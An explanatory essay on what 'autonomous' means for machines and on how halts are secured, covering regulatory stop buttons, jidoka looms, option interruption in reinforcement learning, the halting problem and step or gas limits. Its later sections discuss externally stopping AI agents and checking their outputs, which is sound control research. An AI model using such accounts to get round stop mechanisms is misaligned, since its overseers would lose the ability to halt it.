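# Machine autonomy and the power to halt a process

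## What do people mean when they call a machine autonomous?

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to act, or to decide how to act, without depending on something outside itself. People call vacuum cleaners, mining trucks, driverless taxis, weapons and computer programs autonomous, but they disagree about what the machine must be independent of. Most engineers and regulators mean independence from a human operator. Others mean independence from a fixed procedure, from other people's goals, or from principles the machine did not adopt for itself. A machine can be independent in one of these ways and dependent in the others, so two people can agree on every fact about a robot arm and still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

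*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) traces the word "autonomous" to the Greek *autonomia*, giving oneself the law, and philosophers still mean roughly that by it. Little machinery gives itself a law in any serious sense. Most machines that people call autonomous simply carry out a task with nobody at the controls.

People who ask whether an autonomous machine can halt may mean either of two powers. A self-initiated stop is a halt that the machine decides on and carries out itself, while an external stop is one that a person or another system imposes. A driverless taxi makes a self-initiated stop when it pulls over because a sensor has failed, and an external stop when an employee in a control room orders it to the kerb. For the most part, definitions of autonomy do not settle which of these powers an autonomous machine must have or must lack.

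### Independence from an operator

In robotics, autonomy is usually defined in relation to a human operator. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes 2005 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under which a fully autonomous system should accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, "without human intervention". The paper calls this idea decision autonomy, the ability of a system to implement decisions without human oversight, and observes that regulators around the world have begun to define autonomy this way.

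The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". According to a recital, this means "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and a capability to operate without human intervention.

Judging by the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system needs very little autonomy to meet the autonomy requirement in the EU's AI Act. Systems range from fully manual to fully independent of human involvement, and only the fully manual ones fail the requirement. A system that waits for a person to type in its input still passes, provided that nobody manually controls the output or specifies it exactly. So does an expert system, a program that reasons from knowledge that specialists have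 encoded, when it produces a recommendation from what a user enters. A system's level of autonomy therefore matters more than whether it meets the requirement. The Commission treats that level as an important consideration for providers when they design human oversight.

The Union's newer rules on machinery use a narrower phrase. They define autonomous mobile machinery as having a mode in which all its essential safety functions work, within its area of operation, "without permanent interaction of an operator". The word "permanent" leaves room for an operator who steps in now and then. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the German research institute bidt, objects that a machine would lose its autonomy under this definition as soon as one essential safety function failed, when intuitively it would only have ceased to be safe. The objection seems right, and people often confuse whether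 a machine runs by itself with whether it runs well.

### Intervention not needed, or not possible

"Without human intervention" can mean that intervention is not needed, because the machine will finish the job if everybody leaves it alone. It can also mean that intervention is not possible, because nobody could change what the machine does even if they tried. Neither meaning implies the other.

Whether a machine needs human help is a separate question from whether people can intervene in its operation. A driverless taxi may need no help on an ordinary trip while its company keeps a working remote stop. A program that has spread to computers its author cannot reach also needs no help, but its author cannot stop it. A hand-operated crane needs a person at every moment, and that person can stop it. A space probe with a jammed antenna may badly need a human command and be unable to receive it.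 Few people would call the probe more autonomous because it had lost contact.

Most definitions in engineering and law make better sense if "autonomous" means that human intervention is not needed, rather than that it is impossible. NIST's guidance describes what a system can accomplish if nobody steps in. The AI Act refers to a capability to operate without intervention, and Article 14 of the Act confirms this reading by requiring developers of high-risk systems, those with uses that the law subjects to stricter duties, to let a person interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, one in which it does no further harm. Legislators would hardly have required such a button on autonomous systems if they thought autonomy made intervention impossible.

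Some sources use the other reading, that human intervention is not possible. The British Standards Institution (BSI) maintains a vocabulary for future aviation, whose entry *human out of the loop* (2024) adopts a definition from the standards body ASTM International: a system in which "a human is not able to intervene or provide guidance", and which has the authority to act without human oversight. The same label can have a weaker meaning. In *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, "human-out-of-the-loop" is the highest of four levels of autonomy, at which people can only decide whether to use the application and perhaps give it a general instruction, such as an autonomous vehicle's destination. The wording leaves unclear whether a passenger who has chosen to use the vehicle can reverse that choice mid-journey. By contrast, some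 definitions make a person's retained authority part of autonomy itself.

### Independence from a fixed procedure

Fire alarms and airbags have acted without human control for decades, and bidt uses them to show that autonomy requires more than the absence of an operator. On its account, autonomous systems also perform tasks so complex that designers cannot specify in advance what the machine should do in every situation. As a result, even the developers cannot always predict its behaviour.

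The German engineering academy acatech, as quoted by bidt, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, in a way adapted to the situation, "without human control or detailed programming". A NIST framework for unmanned vehicles lists the abilities a system needs, from sensing and perceiving to planning, deciding and acting. The system uses them to achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. Under both definitions, the machine is given a goal and chooses how to reach it. This is operational autonomy, which means carrying out a task, including choosing the means, without a person acting at each step. In automation, the machine instead follows a procedure that people fixed beforehand.

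The AI Act draws a similar boundary. It excludes systems that rest on rules defined "solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", but the European Commission discusses this exclusion under inference rather than autonomy. Inference is a system's capacity to work out how to generate its outputs, and the Commission treats it as what brings autonomy about. Its examples include a robot arm that has learned to grasp objects by trial and error. An arm that repeats a path programmed by a technician would be excluded, even if no operator touched either arm.

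A machine that is "not explicitly programmed" still follows a procedure. A trained neural network executes a fixed series of arithmetical steps, and a chess program follows a search procedure that its programmers wrote line by line, although they could not have said which move it would play. The phrase can only mean that nobody wrote down the response to the particular situation. How much choice a machine has over its means therefore depends partly on the level at which one describes it, and any definition will leave borderline cases.

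AI companies differ in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions of "agent". OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasizes the operator's absence. Anthropic's definition emphasizes the choice of means, describing systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A program that runs one long fixed script could meet OpenAI's definition.

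### Independence from other people's goals

In a more demanding sense, a machine is autonomous only if it pursues something of its own. The best-known statement of this idea comes from the 1990s, when researchers were trying to distinguish the new "software agents" from ordinary programs. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser compared about a dozen definitions and proposed one meant to capture what they had in common. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and thereby affects what it will sense later.

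Franklin and Graesser tested their definition on extreme cases. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change what it receives next, and because it runs once and then stays idle until somebody calls it again. They accepted that a thermostat qualifies, since it senses the temperature, acts on it, and senses the result.

Franklin and Graesser's definition does not contain the word "autonomy". They thought it did not need to, since an agent that follows its own agenda selects its own actions. They imagined an agent whose single drive is to do what George tells him. He consults George and then obeys, and each step follows from his own drive. They put this agent on the fuzzy boundary of their notion. They also allow that a software agent's goals are "designed in by some other agent", so an agenda is the machine's own if it operates inside the machine, wherever it came from.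 On that reading, almost any feedback device has its own agenda.

On a stronger definition, autonomy depends on where a system's goals come from. Luck and d'Inverno, two researchers on multi-agent systems, count an agent as autonomous only if it generates its goals from its own motivations. The main international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), includes a version of this idea. It calls a system autonomous if the system can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without anyone outside it intervening, controlling it or overseeing it. The opposite is heteronomy, the characteristic of a system that operates under such constraints.

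This definition is much stricter than ordinary usage. A taxi that chooses its route, speed and lane doesn't qualify, because it has changed neither its goal nor its domain of use. It would have to change its own destination or decide to operate outside the area its makers intended. The ISO/IEC standard accordingly describes AI systems as operating with varying levels of *automation*, where the AI Act refers to varying levels of autonomy, and it defines an AI agent as an automated entity. It defines an "automated" system as one that functions, under specified conditions, without human intervention, which is nearly the phrase NIST used for full autonomy. The same machine can therefore be fully autonomous in one document and merely automated in the other. In AI Standards Hub's description of a draft of the standard, heteronomous systems range from those under direct control to those under no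 external control, so the absence of a controller would not by itself make a machine autonomous.

bidt points out that this strict definition contradicts several others, which state explicitly that people set the goals, and asks how a system's own goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. Some readers soften the definition. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) cites it as an example of autonomy defined by the absence of human oversight, which leaves out the part about changing goals. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds terms for generative AI but leaves the definition of autonomy unchanged. In its favour, the definition isolates something that worries people. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* argues against systems that can develop their own objectives and have no responsible human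 oversight, not against machines such as a vacuum cleaner that plans its own path round the furniture.

### Independence from outside principles, and self-maintenance

In the sense that comes from Immanuel Kant, an agent is autonomous when it acts on principles that it adopts for reasons, and not merely on impulse or command. This can be called self-legislating autonomy. It requires more than choosing one's own goals, since someone who takes up a new aim every morning on a whim does that without any principle for choosing them. John Hooker bases his account of ethical machines on this sense of autonomy.

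Discussions of machine autonomy often replace "law" with "goal" without comment. The computer scientist Sanchis (2007) makes the change openly in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*. He starts from the old definition, in which an autonomous person or community determines the law to which it is subject, replaces "law" with "goal", and arrives at the view of Luck and d'Inverno. This is a reasonable way to get something programmable, but it removes the part about reasons, and a machine that generates goals may have no reason to pursue them.

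Biologists and some robotics researchers use "autonomous" in another sense, to describe a system that maintains itself. A living cell, for example, takes in material and energy and uses them to rebuild the parts that take them in and do the rebuilding, a process called autopoiesis, or self-production. Sanchis calls this "organic autonomy" and associates it with Francisco Varela and Paul Bourgine. Cihon and colleagues distinguish "constitutive" autonomy, which concerns how a system makes itself what it is, from "behavioral" autonomy, which concerns its interactions. They set the constitutive kind aside as unhelpful for governing deployed software.

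*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes six levels of autonomy, from a deterministic, transparent system to an "autopoietic" one that modifies or replicates itself. The top level keeps only part of the biological idea, because a program that copies itself still depends on processors, electricity and cooling that it does nothing to maintain. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) quotes a notion of independent action that excludes outside inputs of material or energy, which is too strict because it would rule out any animal that eats.

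### Automation, agency and authority

Three neighbouring words cause much of the remaining confusion.

Automation primarily describes an activity, whereas autonomy describes a system. bidt prefers "automated driving" to "automated vehicle" because people automate the driving, not the car. Writers disagree about whether enough automation eventually amounts to autonomy. The levels of driving automation encourage the view that it does, because many people read the top level as "autonomous". The aviation vocabulary of BSI (2024) treats autonomy as a scale of human oversight and control, and notes that more automation of a task can enable autonomy. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) distinguishes five aspects of autonomy, including the management of goals, and says that improving autonomy in one aspect means replacing human intervention in that aspect. In its example, industrial controllers run a factory's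 production line while qualified staff supervise and coordinate, so the line is automatic but the factory as a whole is not autonomous.

Agency is the capacity to act, and it is a broader notion than autonomy. Franklin and Graesser found two everyday meanings of "agent" behind the technical definitions: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent is both. Under a standard textbook definition, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, this definition covers every program. Lassiter and Bent therefore treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, coherence over time, and autonomy, which they explain as the capacity to operate without external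 guidance.

A machine's authority is what its principal, the person or body it acts for, permits it to do. A principal can forbid tasks the machine is able to do, or permit tasks it does not do well. RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* describes an aviation model, Pilot Authorization and Task Control, which assigns levels of authorisation starting from level 0, where the pilot has full authority. Changing the level changes who may decide, but not necessarily how well the aircraft flies.

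Software shows clearly that ability and authority are separate. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building language-model agents, has three settings for human input. On "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. On "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to end. On "never", it does not wait for a person once it has started. The language model can be the same in all three cases. Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of ten applications built on AutoGen and placed seven at the level where agents never consult the user. This is still the "not needed" reading of autonomy, because the user may still be able to shut down a program that does not wait for input.

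A machine has delegated autonomy when a principal gives it freedom to decide within limits and can take that freedom back. *An interdisciplinary conceptual study of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* uses the phrase for actions and decisions that people entrust to a system case by case or task by task. It contrasts this with "direct" autonomy, exercised without any intermediary, and regards the direct kind as beyond present AI.

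### Autonomous in what respect?

The question "Is it autonomous?" is incomplete. Sanchis proposes to speak of autonomy only with regard to an attribute, meaning a definite feature such as mobility, perception or the ability to copy oneself. He argues that treating autonomy as a property of the whole agent leads to a paradox. Under one influential definition, an autonomous agent acts without direct intervention and has control over its actions and internal state. Human beings do not control their internal state or everything they do, yet nobody seriously denies that they have some autonomy.

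Under his definition, an agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it can choose nondeterministically among several policies for using that attribute and can change the policy while it is running. A deterministic component first selects one policy *P*ᵢ from the list *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, where *n* > 1. A nondeterministic component may then confirm that selection or replace it. Its options also include *P*₀, the empty policy, under which the agent triggers no policy.

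Sanchis built such an agent. It travelled around a network of Linux computers, collected the names of the users logged in at each, and e-mailed them to its owner. Its two mobility policies were to jump to a random machine and to follow a circular route back to its starting point. After a deterministic component made a selection, the program kept that selection, forced a random jump, or fell back on the empty policy, each with its own probability. The agent counted as autonomous in mobility but not in perception, because it had only one way of perceiving and so had no choice to make.

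The demand for nondeterminism is the weak point, because an agent can be unpredictable without directing itself. Sanchis wants a random element because an agent with only the deterministic component would be "a simple program", and because randomness keeps the agent from being steered by any regular form of command. But this requirement would admit a thermostat with two heating programmes, a rule for choosing between them and a random number generator that sometimes overrides the rule, and it would exclude a careful driver who always takes the best road.

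Even without the dice, autonomy is relative to an attribute. Castelfranchi and Falcone, whose work Sanchis discusses, go further and treat it as a three-place relation, in which *X* is autonomous from *Y* about *B*. A complete question about a machine's autonomy therefore specifies both what the machine is independent of and in which matter. The taxi chooses lanes independently of its passenger but depends on him for the destination.

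### Four machines

The following table applies the definitions to four cases. The thermostat switches the heating on and off at a set temperature. The factory arm repeats a programmed welding path and does not sense the parts. The robotaxi drives to a passenger's chosen destination within an area set by its company, whose staff can order it to stop. The coding agent receives a request for a new feature, writes the code, runs tests and revises its work without consulting anyone, though its user can end the process. Franklin and Graesser judged the thermostat themselves. The other entries come from applying each definition's wording, and some are open to argument.

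| Definition | Thermostat | Factory arm | Robotaxi | Coding agent | Is stopping part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2005: completes its mission without human intervention | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside its area | Yes | No |
| AI Act: some degree of independence from human involvement | Marginal, and not an AI system | Marginal, and not an AI system | Yes | Yes | No; a separate article requires a stop for high-risk systems |
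| acatech: finds its own means to a given goal | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Franklin and Graesser: pursues its own agenda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No; their commentary touches on it |
| ISO/IEC: can change its own goal or domain of use | No | No | No | No | No |
| Kantian: acts on principles it adopts for reasons | No | No | No | Disputed | No |
| Biological: maintains itself | No | No | No | No | No |
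| Sanchis: chooses among policies for an attribute | No | No | Perhaps, for its route | Probably, for its use of tools | No; his model includes an empty policy |
| ASTM: nobody is able to intervene | No | No | No | No | Indirectly: it rules out an external stop |

The thermostat passes two tests that the average person would expect it to fail. The robotaxi, which is probably the average person's idea of an autonomous machine, fails the international standard. Small design changes alter which tests a machine passes. An arm that had learned to grasp unfamiliar parts would pass acatech's test and Franklin and Graesser's. A coding agent that dropped the requested feature and took up another project would begin to meet the ISO/IEC definition, though its user would presumably report this as a fault.

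The last column is nearly empty, but little follows from that, because a definition that doesn't mention stopping is compatible with a machine that can halt itself and with one that cannot, and usually with an external stop as well. Sources that do mention stopping do so only in passing. Franklin and Graesser remark that a software agent typically "runs until it decides not to", meaning that it stops itself, and that a human can pull the plug "but not always", since an agent that moves across the internet may be impossible to recall. Their definition covers agents whether or not anyone can unplug them. In Sanchis's program, the empty policy ended the agent's run on whatever computer it had reached. He adds that an agent with more abilities could have taken the same option, stayed on that computer and continued working.

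## How does a machine halt a process, and can it be known in advance that it will?

To stop a machine, a person or device must detect that something is wrong, decide to stop, interrupt the action, and bring the machine to a safe state. Some table saws do all four automatically. A sensor detects a finger touching the blade, a circuit compares the signal with a threshold, a switch cuts the power, and a brake stops the blade.

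Any of these steps can fail while the others work. A saw with a good sensor but no brake would still injure people, because the blade keeps spinning after the motor loses power. The steps can also be split between a person and a machine. When a worker sees smoke and hits the stop button, the worker detects the problem and decides to stop, and the machine does the rest. A self-initiated stop and an external stop may therefore use the same switch and brake, and differ only in where the decision comes from.

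What counts as a safe state depends on what the machine is doing. A saw is harmless once it stops, but an aeroplane isn't safe until it is on the ground, a car needs some distance to stop, and a pump that cools a reactor does the most harm when it stops. A switch that stops machines like these is easy to build, but using it may make things worse unless the designers have worked out what happens next.

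People use "stop" for several different events. A machine finishes when it has done its task. It refuses to start when some condition for beginning is missing, as when a saw will not run with its guard open. It pauses when it keeps what it needs to resume later, and it aborts when it abandons the task before completing it. Refusing is usually the least disruptive, since nothing is moving yet and no work is half done. A machine that can finish cannot necessarily abort. A factory arm that repeats a programmed path finishes every weld, even on a part that has slipped out of place.

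### The loom that stopped itself

In most machinery, the ability to stop is a safety feature added to something that already runs by itself. In at least one well-known case, though, the ability to stop made the machine independent.

A loom passes a horizontal thread, the weft, back and forth through a set of vertical threads, the warp. If a thread breaks and the loom keeps going, it produces flawed cloth until somebody notices, so somebody has to watch it. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group, developed a power loom with a device that stopped it when the weft broke. Toyota traces its whole production system back to his automatic looms, including the Type G of 1924, which could also change shuttles without stopping. The company's accounts differ on which thread triggered the stop, though the principle is the same either way. Toyota's virtual factory tour describes a loom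 that stopped when the vertical yarn tore or ran out.

A weaver watched a loom mainly to detect broken threads and decide when to stop, which are the first two steps of a halt. Once the loom did both and also stopped itself, the weaver had to come only when a thread broke and could tend other looms in the meantime. The loom could not mend the thread, but stopping prevented further damage until someone arrived.

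Toyota calls this principle *jidoka*, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch". It also renders the word as "autonomation", a term it uses in place of "automation". In a modern plant, a machine that detects an abnormality stops and lights up a display board, the andon, which shows workers where the problem is. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord. Toyota's *Jidoka*, a guide from the company's British magazine, distinguishes "mechanical jidoka", in which the equipment stops itself, from "human jidoka", in which an operator stops the flow after noticing something suspicious. Toyota thus uses one word for both the self-initiated stop and the external stop, and evidently sees no tension between them.

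Jidoka lets a machine run without supervision, but the machine still needs human intervention, so it does not fit NIST's description of full autonomy as completing a mission without such intervention. A loom with the stopping device interrupts its work more often than a loom without one, and each interruption requires a person. Measuring autonomy by hours of uninterrupted running would therefore rank the plain loom higher, even though it produces worse cloth.

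The loom built by Toyota's founder responded to a condition that a person had chosen beforehand, so Toyota's claim that it had a built-in capability to make judgments somewhat overstates what it did. By the company's own description, engineers building such equipment first do the work by hand, establish what counts as an abnormality, and only then build its detection into the machine. Weaving suits this method unusually well because a broken thread is easy to detect and a stopped loom is safe, with the cloth where it was. Whether such a stop makes a machine autonomous in any richer sense is a separate question.

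### Breaking off when something better is available

A broken thread always calls for a stop, but in many tasks the decision to stop depends on what else the machine could do. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, provides a precise way to make that comparison. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which at each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less.

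Single actions in this model last one step, which is awkward for describing activities such as fetching a parcel. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, therefore introduced "options", courses of action that last for a variable time. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the agent may begin the option;
- a policy *π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option lasts;
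- a termination condition *β*, which gives, for each state the agent arrives in, the probability that the option ends there.

An option for opening a door might be available only where there is a door, consist of reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and end when the door is open. For a robot that docks with its battery charger, *I* might contain the states in which the charger is in sight, and *β* could equal 1 when the robot has docked or the charger goes out of sight.

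This scheme can represent some ordinary kinds of stopping. Refusing to start corresponds to being outside the initiation set. Finishing and aborting both fall under *β*, and the formalism does not distinguish docking successfully from losing sight of the charger. It has no separate way to represent pausing, though the agent can choose the same option again later if the state allows it. In the basic version, *β* depends only on the current state, so an option cannot end because it has gone on too long. Sutton and colleagues allow for time limits with a second type of option, whose decisions may depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

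An agent that has chosen an option need not see it through. Let *μ* be the rule by which the agent chooses among its options. *Q*(*s*, *o*) is the expected reward if the agent, now in state *s*, continues with option *o* until it ends and then goes back to choosing by *μ*. *V*(*s*) is the expected reward if it drops *o* now and chooses afresh by *μ*. The new rule is to break off whenever

*Q*(*s*, *o*) < *V*(*s*).

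An agent can interrupt an option when continuing has a lower expected value than choosing again. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent that does this never has a lower expected value, from any starting state, than one that completes every option. If there is any chance of an interruption along the way, its expected value is strictly higher. The agent gains even if it interrupts only some of the times when continuing has the lower value.

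To prove this, suppose the agent applies the new rule only to its first option and then returns to its old behavior. The old and new behaviors are identical until the moment of interruption. At that moment the old behavior yields *Q* and the new one yields *V*, which is larger, so using the rule once cannot make the result worse. The same reasoning applies to the second option, then the third, and in the limit the agent uses the rule all the time.

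An invented example shows where the gain comes from. A delivery robot sets out across a courtyard towards a gate. In 80% of cases it finds the gate open, and continuing is worth 8. In the other 20% the gate is locked and the robot would have to wait for a guard, so continuing is worth only 2. Turning round and choosing another route is worth 5. A robot that always carries on can expect

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

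A robot that turns round at a locked gate can expect

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4.

The gain of 0.6 is the 3 points that the robot saves at a locked gate, multiplied by the 20% chance of meeting one.

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on a navigation task. An agent had to cross a flat space in as few steps as possible, using seven controllers that each headed straight for a particular landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it had to reach each landmark before choosing again, and 474 when it could interrupt a controller and cut the corner. The best possible path, planned in single small movements, took 425. In another test, the agent had to move a mass along a line and bring it to rest at a target. Completing both available manoeuvres meant slowing almost to a halt midway and took over 200 steps, while breaking off the first one early took 121. Interruption required very little extra computation,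 because the agent had already calculated the values it needed when planning.

The result assumes that those values are correct, so when a machine stops itself, accurate detection matters as much as the ability to stop. Suppose the delivery robot's camera mistakes an open gate for a locked one in a quarter of the cases where the gate is open, and turning round is still worth 5 in those cases. The robot now carries on in 60% of cases and turns round in 40%, so it can expect 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, the same as if it never stopped. With a worse camera, it would do better never to stop.

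"Value" here also means whatever the designers chose to reward. An interrupted agent always switches to another option, so it will stand still only if standing still is one of its options and ranks high enough. In the navigation task, every step counted against the agent, so standing still would have been the worst thing it could do. The theorem also does not cover someone else's decision to stop the agent. It applies to an agent that compares its prospects as it goes, and such an agent needs no guarantee beforehand about when or whether it will stop.

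### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. It is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose a program *H* could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use *H* inside another program, *Q*, which takes the text of any program *p* as its input. *Q* first runs *H* to check whether *p* would halt if given its own text. If *H* outputs yes, *Q* goes into an endless loop, and if *H* outputs no, *Q* halts. When *Q* is run on its own text, it therefore loops if *H* predicts that it will halt, and halts if *H* predicts that it won't. *H* is wrong in both cases,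 so no such program can exist.

Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. According to Hamkins and Nenu, the paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will print digits forever, and that none can determine for every machine whether it will ever print a particular symbol. The second problem is equivalent to the halting problem. Stephen Kleene gave the now familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since his framework made the result possible.

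The theorem shows that no single method can determine for every program whether it halts, but it is still possible to prove that a particular program does. For many programs this is trivial. A program without loops or other ways of repeating itself, for example, must come to an end. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) point out in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that an observer can also run the program and wait. The observer will find out if the program halts, but will wait forever if it doesn't, without learning that it never will.

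In practice, tools and even general-purpose language models are rather good at predicting whether a program will halt. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) gave five language models 2,328 programs from a 2025 competition for software-verification tools and asked whether each would terminate on every input. A correct verdict of "terminates" earned 2 points, while the dangerous mistake of giving that verdict to a program that could run for ever lost 32. Each model judged each program ten times, and its answer counted as "unknown" if the verdicts disagreed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, would have come second and third in the competition, behind a specialised tool called PROTON.

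The models were much worse at proving their verdicts than at reaching them. When a model judged that a program could run for ever, it also had to describe an endless run in a form that a separate tool could check. GPT-5 managed this for about 41% of the programs it had correctly identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for slightly fewer. Performance also fell as programs got longer. The test required no proof when a model judged that a program would terminate, although this is the verdict that anyone counting on a halt would rely on. A model's opinion is therefore good evidence that a program will stop, but it does not guarantee it.

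### Arguments from undecidability

Some writers draw much larger conclusions from the halting problem. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* presents the most careful of these arguments as a story about a railway.

Englert and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program is malicious. In their example, a notorious villain who may have reformed has engineered an automated system to control the switches at a junction. Her software might, on a certain date or after a certain signal, send a trolley onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete source code to a robot, which should detain her if the software is malicious on any input and release her if it is harmless on every input. The software is deterministic, the robot has all the relevant information, and there is a single right answer. Even so, any robot will sometimes detain an innocent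 engineer, release a guilty one, or deliberate forever while she remains in custody.

The robot's question remains undecidable even if it accepts only software that is sure to finish quickly. In the last version of Englert and colleagues' story, the engineer also promises that her program runs in linear time, meaning that its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. For any program *B* with a fixed input, we can build a second program *A* that, given an input of length *n*, simulates the first *n* steps of *B* and then stops. If *B* finishes within those *n* steps, *A* executes a malicious instruction before it stops. *A* always stops promptly, but longer inputs let it simulate more of *B*, so some input triggers the malicious instruction if, and only if, *B* eventually halts. Anyone who could tell whether *A* was harmless on all inputs could therefore solve the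 halting problem.

The mathematics is sound, and it shows that a program can be certain to stop even though nobody has a general way of telling what it might do before then. The ethical conclusion is less secure. The robot fails only if it must judge every conceivable program correctly, whereas a real guard meets one engineer with one program. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and artificial. They also deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do any better, so the result does not identify a defect peculiar to machines. Part of their worry is that a government might excuse its weapons' crimes as provably unavoidable errors.

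*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) argues from the halting problem that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". This is false as a general statement. Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, routinely work out the result of a calculation in advance and store the answer. The halting theorem rules out only a method of prediction that works for every program.

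Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that for every truly autonomous system there are undecidable questions about its future behaviour. An agent is autonomous, by Azadi's definition, if it has internal states that do not depend solely on its immediate input, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and both reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi argues that if such an agent can achieve arbitrary goals, it can adopt the goal of imitating a universal computer, using its environment as memory. Whether the agent will ever reach the state that stands for "finished" is then equivalent to the halting problem.

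Azadi's three conditions do not imply that a system is a universal computer. A thermostat that remembers the last hour's temperatures, uses them in its rule for switching the boiler, and so changes the temperature of the room arguably satisfies all three. If it has a small memory and few possible readings, an engineer could write down its response to every situation it can encounter. The argument depends almost entirely on the extra condition about arbitrary goals, and no engineer builds an agent that can achieve any goal whatsoever. Imitating a universal computer also requires unlimited memory. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources, which real systems lack, and denies that AI systems can have genuine autonomy at all. On that view the theorem does not apply to robotaxis or coding agents, and Azadi recommends external controls and rigorous verification for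 AI. A related paper published in April 2026, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, does apply the idea to AI, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways.

Even if these arguments succeed, and nobody can tell whether some agent would ever stop if left alone, it may still be possible to stop it. For example, a wholly unpredictable program can run on a computer with a working power switch.

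### Securing a halt without predicting one

The halting problem was a practical threat to Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs for their users. A malicious user could submit a program with an endless loop and tie up every computer in the network, and no test could reliably screen out all such programs. Ethereum therefore requires each transaction to set a maximum number of computational steps, as its white paper explains in the section *Computation And Turing-Completeness* (Ethereum, 2014). If the program exceeds that number, the network stops it and undoes its effects, but keeps the fee.

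Blockchain Academy Mittweida's *Gas Cost in Ethereum* explains that Ethereum charges for every operation in a unit called gas, and that the sender states in advance how much gas a transaction may use. If a run needs more than that, it stops and the network restores the original state. This includes all four steps of a halt: counting the gas used, comparing it with the limit, stopping the run, and returning to a safe state. Nobody has to know in advance whether the program would have finished, but the network also stops legitimate programs that needed only a little more gas. The network can restore the original state because the program has changed only records, whereas a robot that has poured half a bottle of acid into a tank can't undo its action this way.

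*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems that always reach a final state within a finite number of steps. Its 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, gives the details. A simple neural network always halts because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces a marker that ends the text, which it might never do, so developers cap the length of its output. If someone then puts the model inside a loop, so that it acts, looks at the result and acts again, this cap no longer guarantees that the process will halt unless a counter also limits the whole run.

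Melo and colleagues also suggest a penalty for running too long, larger than any reward the system could earn. This is weaker than a counter because it gives the agent a reason to stop, which helps only if the agent responds to it properly. A counter ends the run regardless of what the agent has calculated.

Melo and colleagues claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable, including whether a system is aligned with its intended goals. This holds in their example because the inputs have a fixed length of *L* bits, so someone could in principle test all 2ᴸ of them. It does not hold when inputs can be of any length. The villain's linear-time program in the railway story always halts, yet no algorithm can determine for all such programs whether they are harmless on every input. Even with a fixed length of 1,000 bits, the number of possible inputs has about 300 digits, far too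 many to test in practice. Melo and colleagues accept that such checks may be infeasible, and that a machine that always halts may still be misaligned.

They suggest checking each output as it appears, which is easier than verifying the whole system beforehand. A separate function tests each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless one. The same idea would protect the workers on the railway, whether or not the engineer had reformed. An interlock, a device that prevents forbidden combinations of settings, could check every switch command against a list of closed tracks and block any that would send a trolley onto one. Whether to keep the engineer in custody would remain an open question, but no longer an urgent one.

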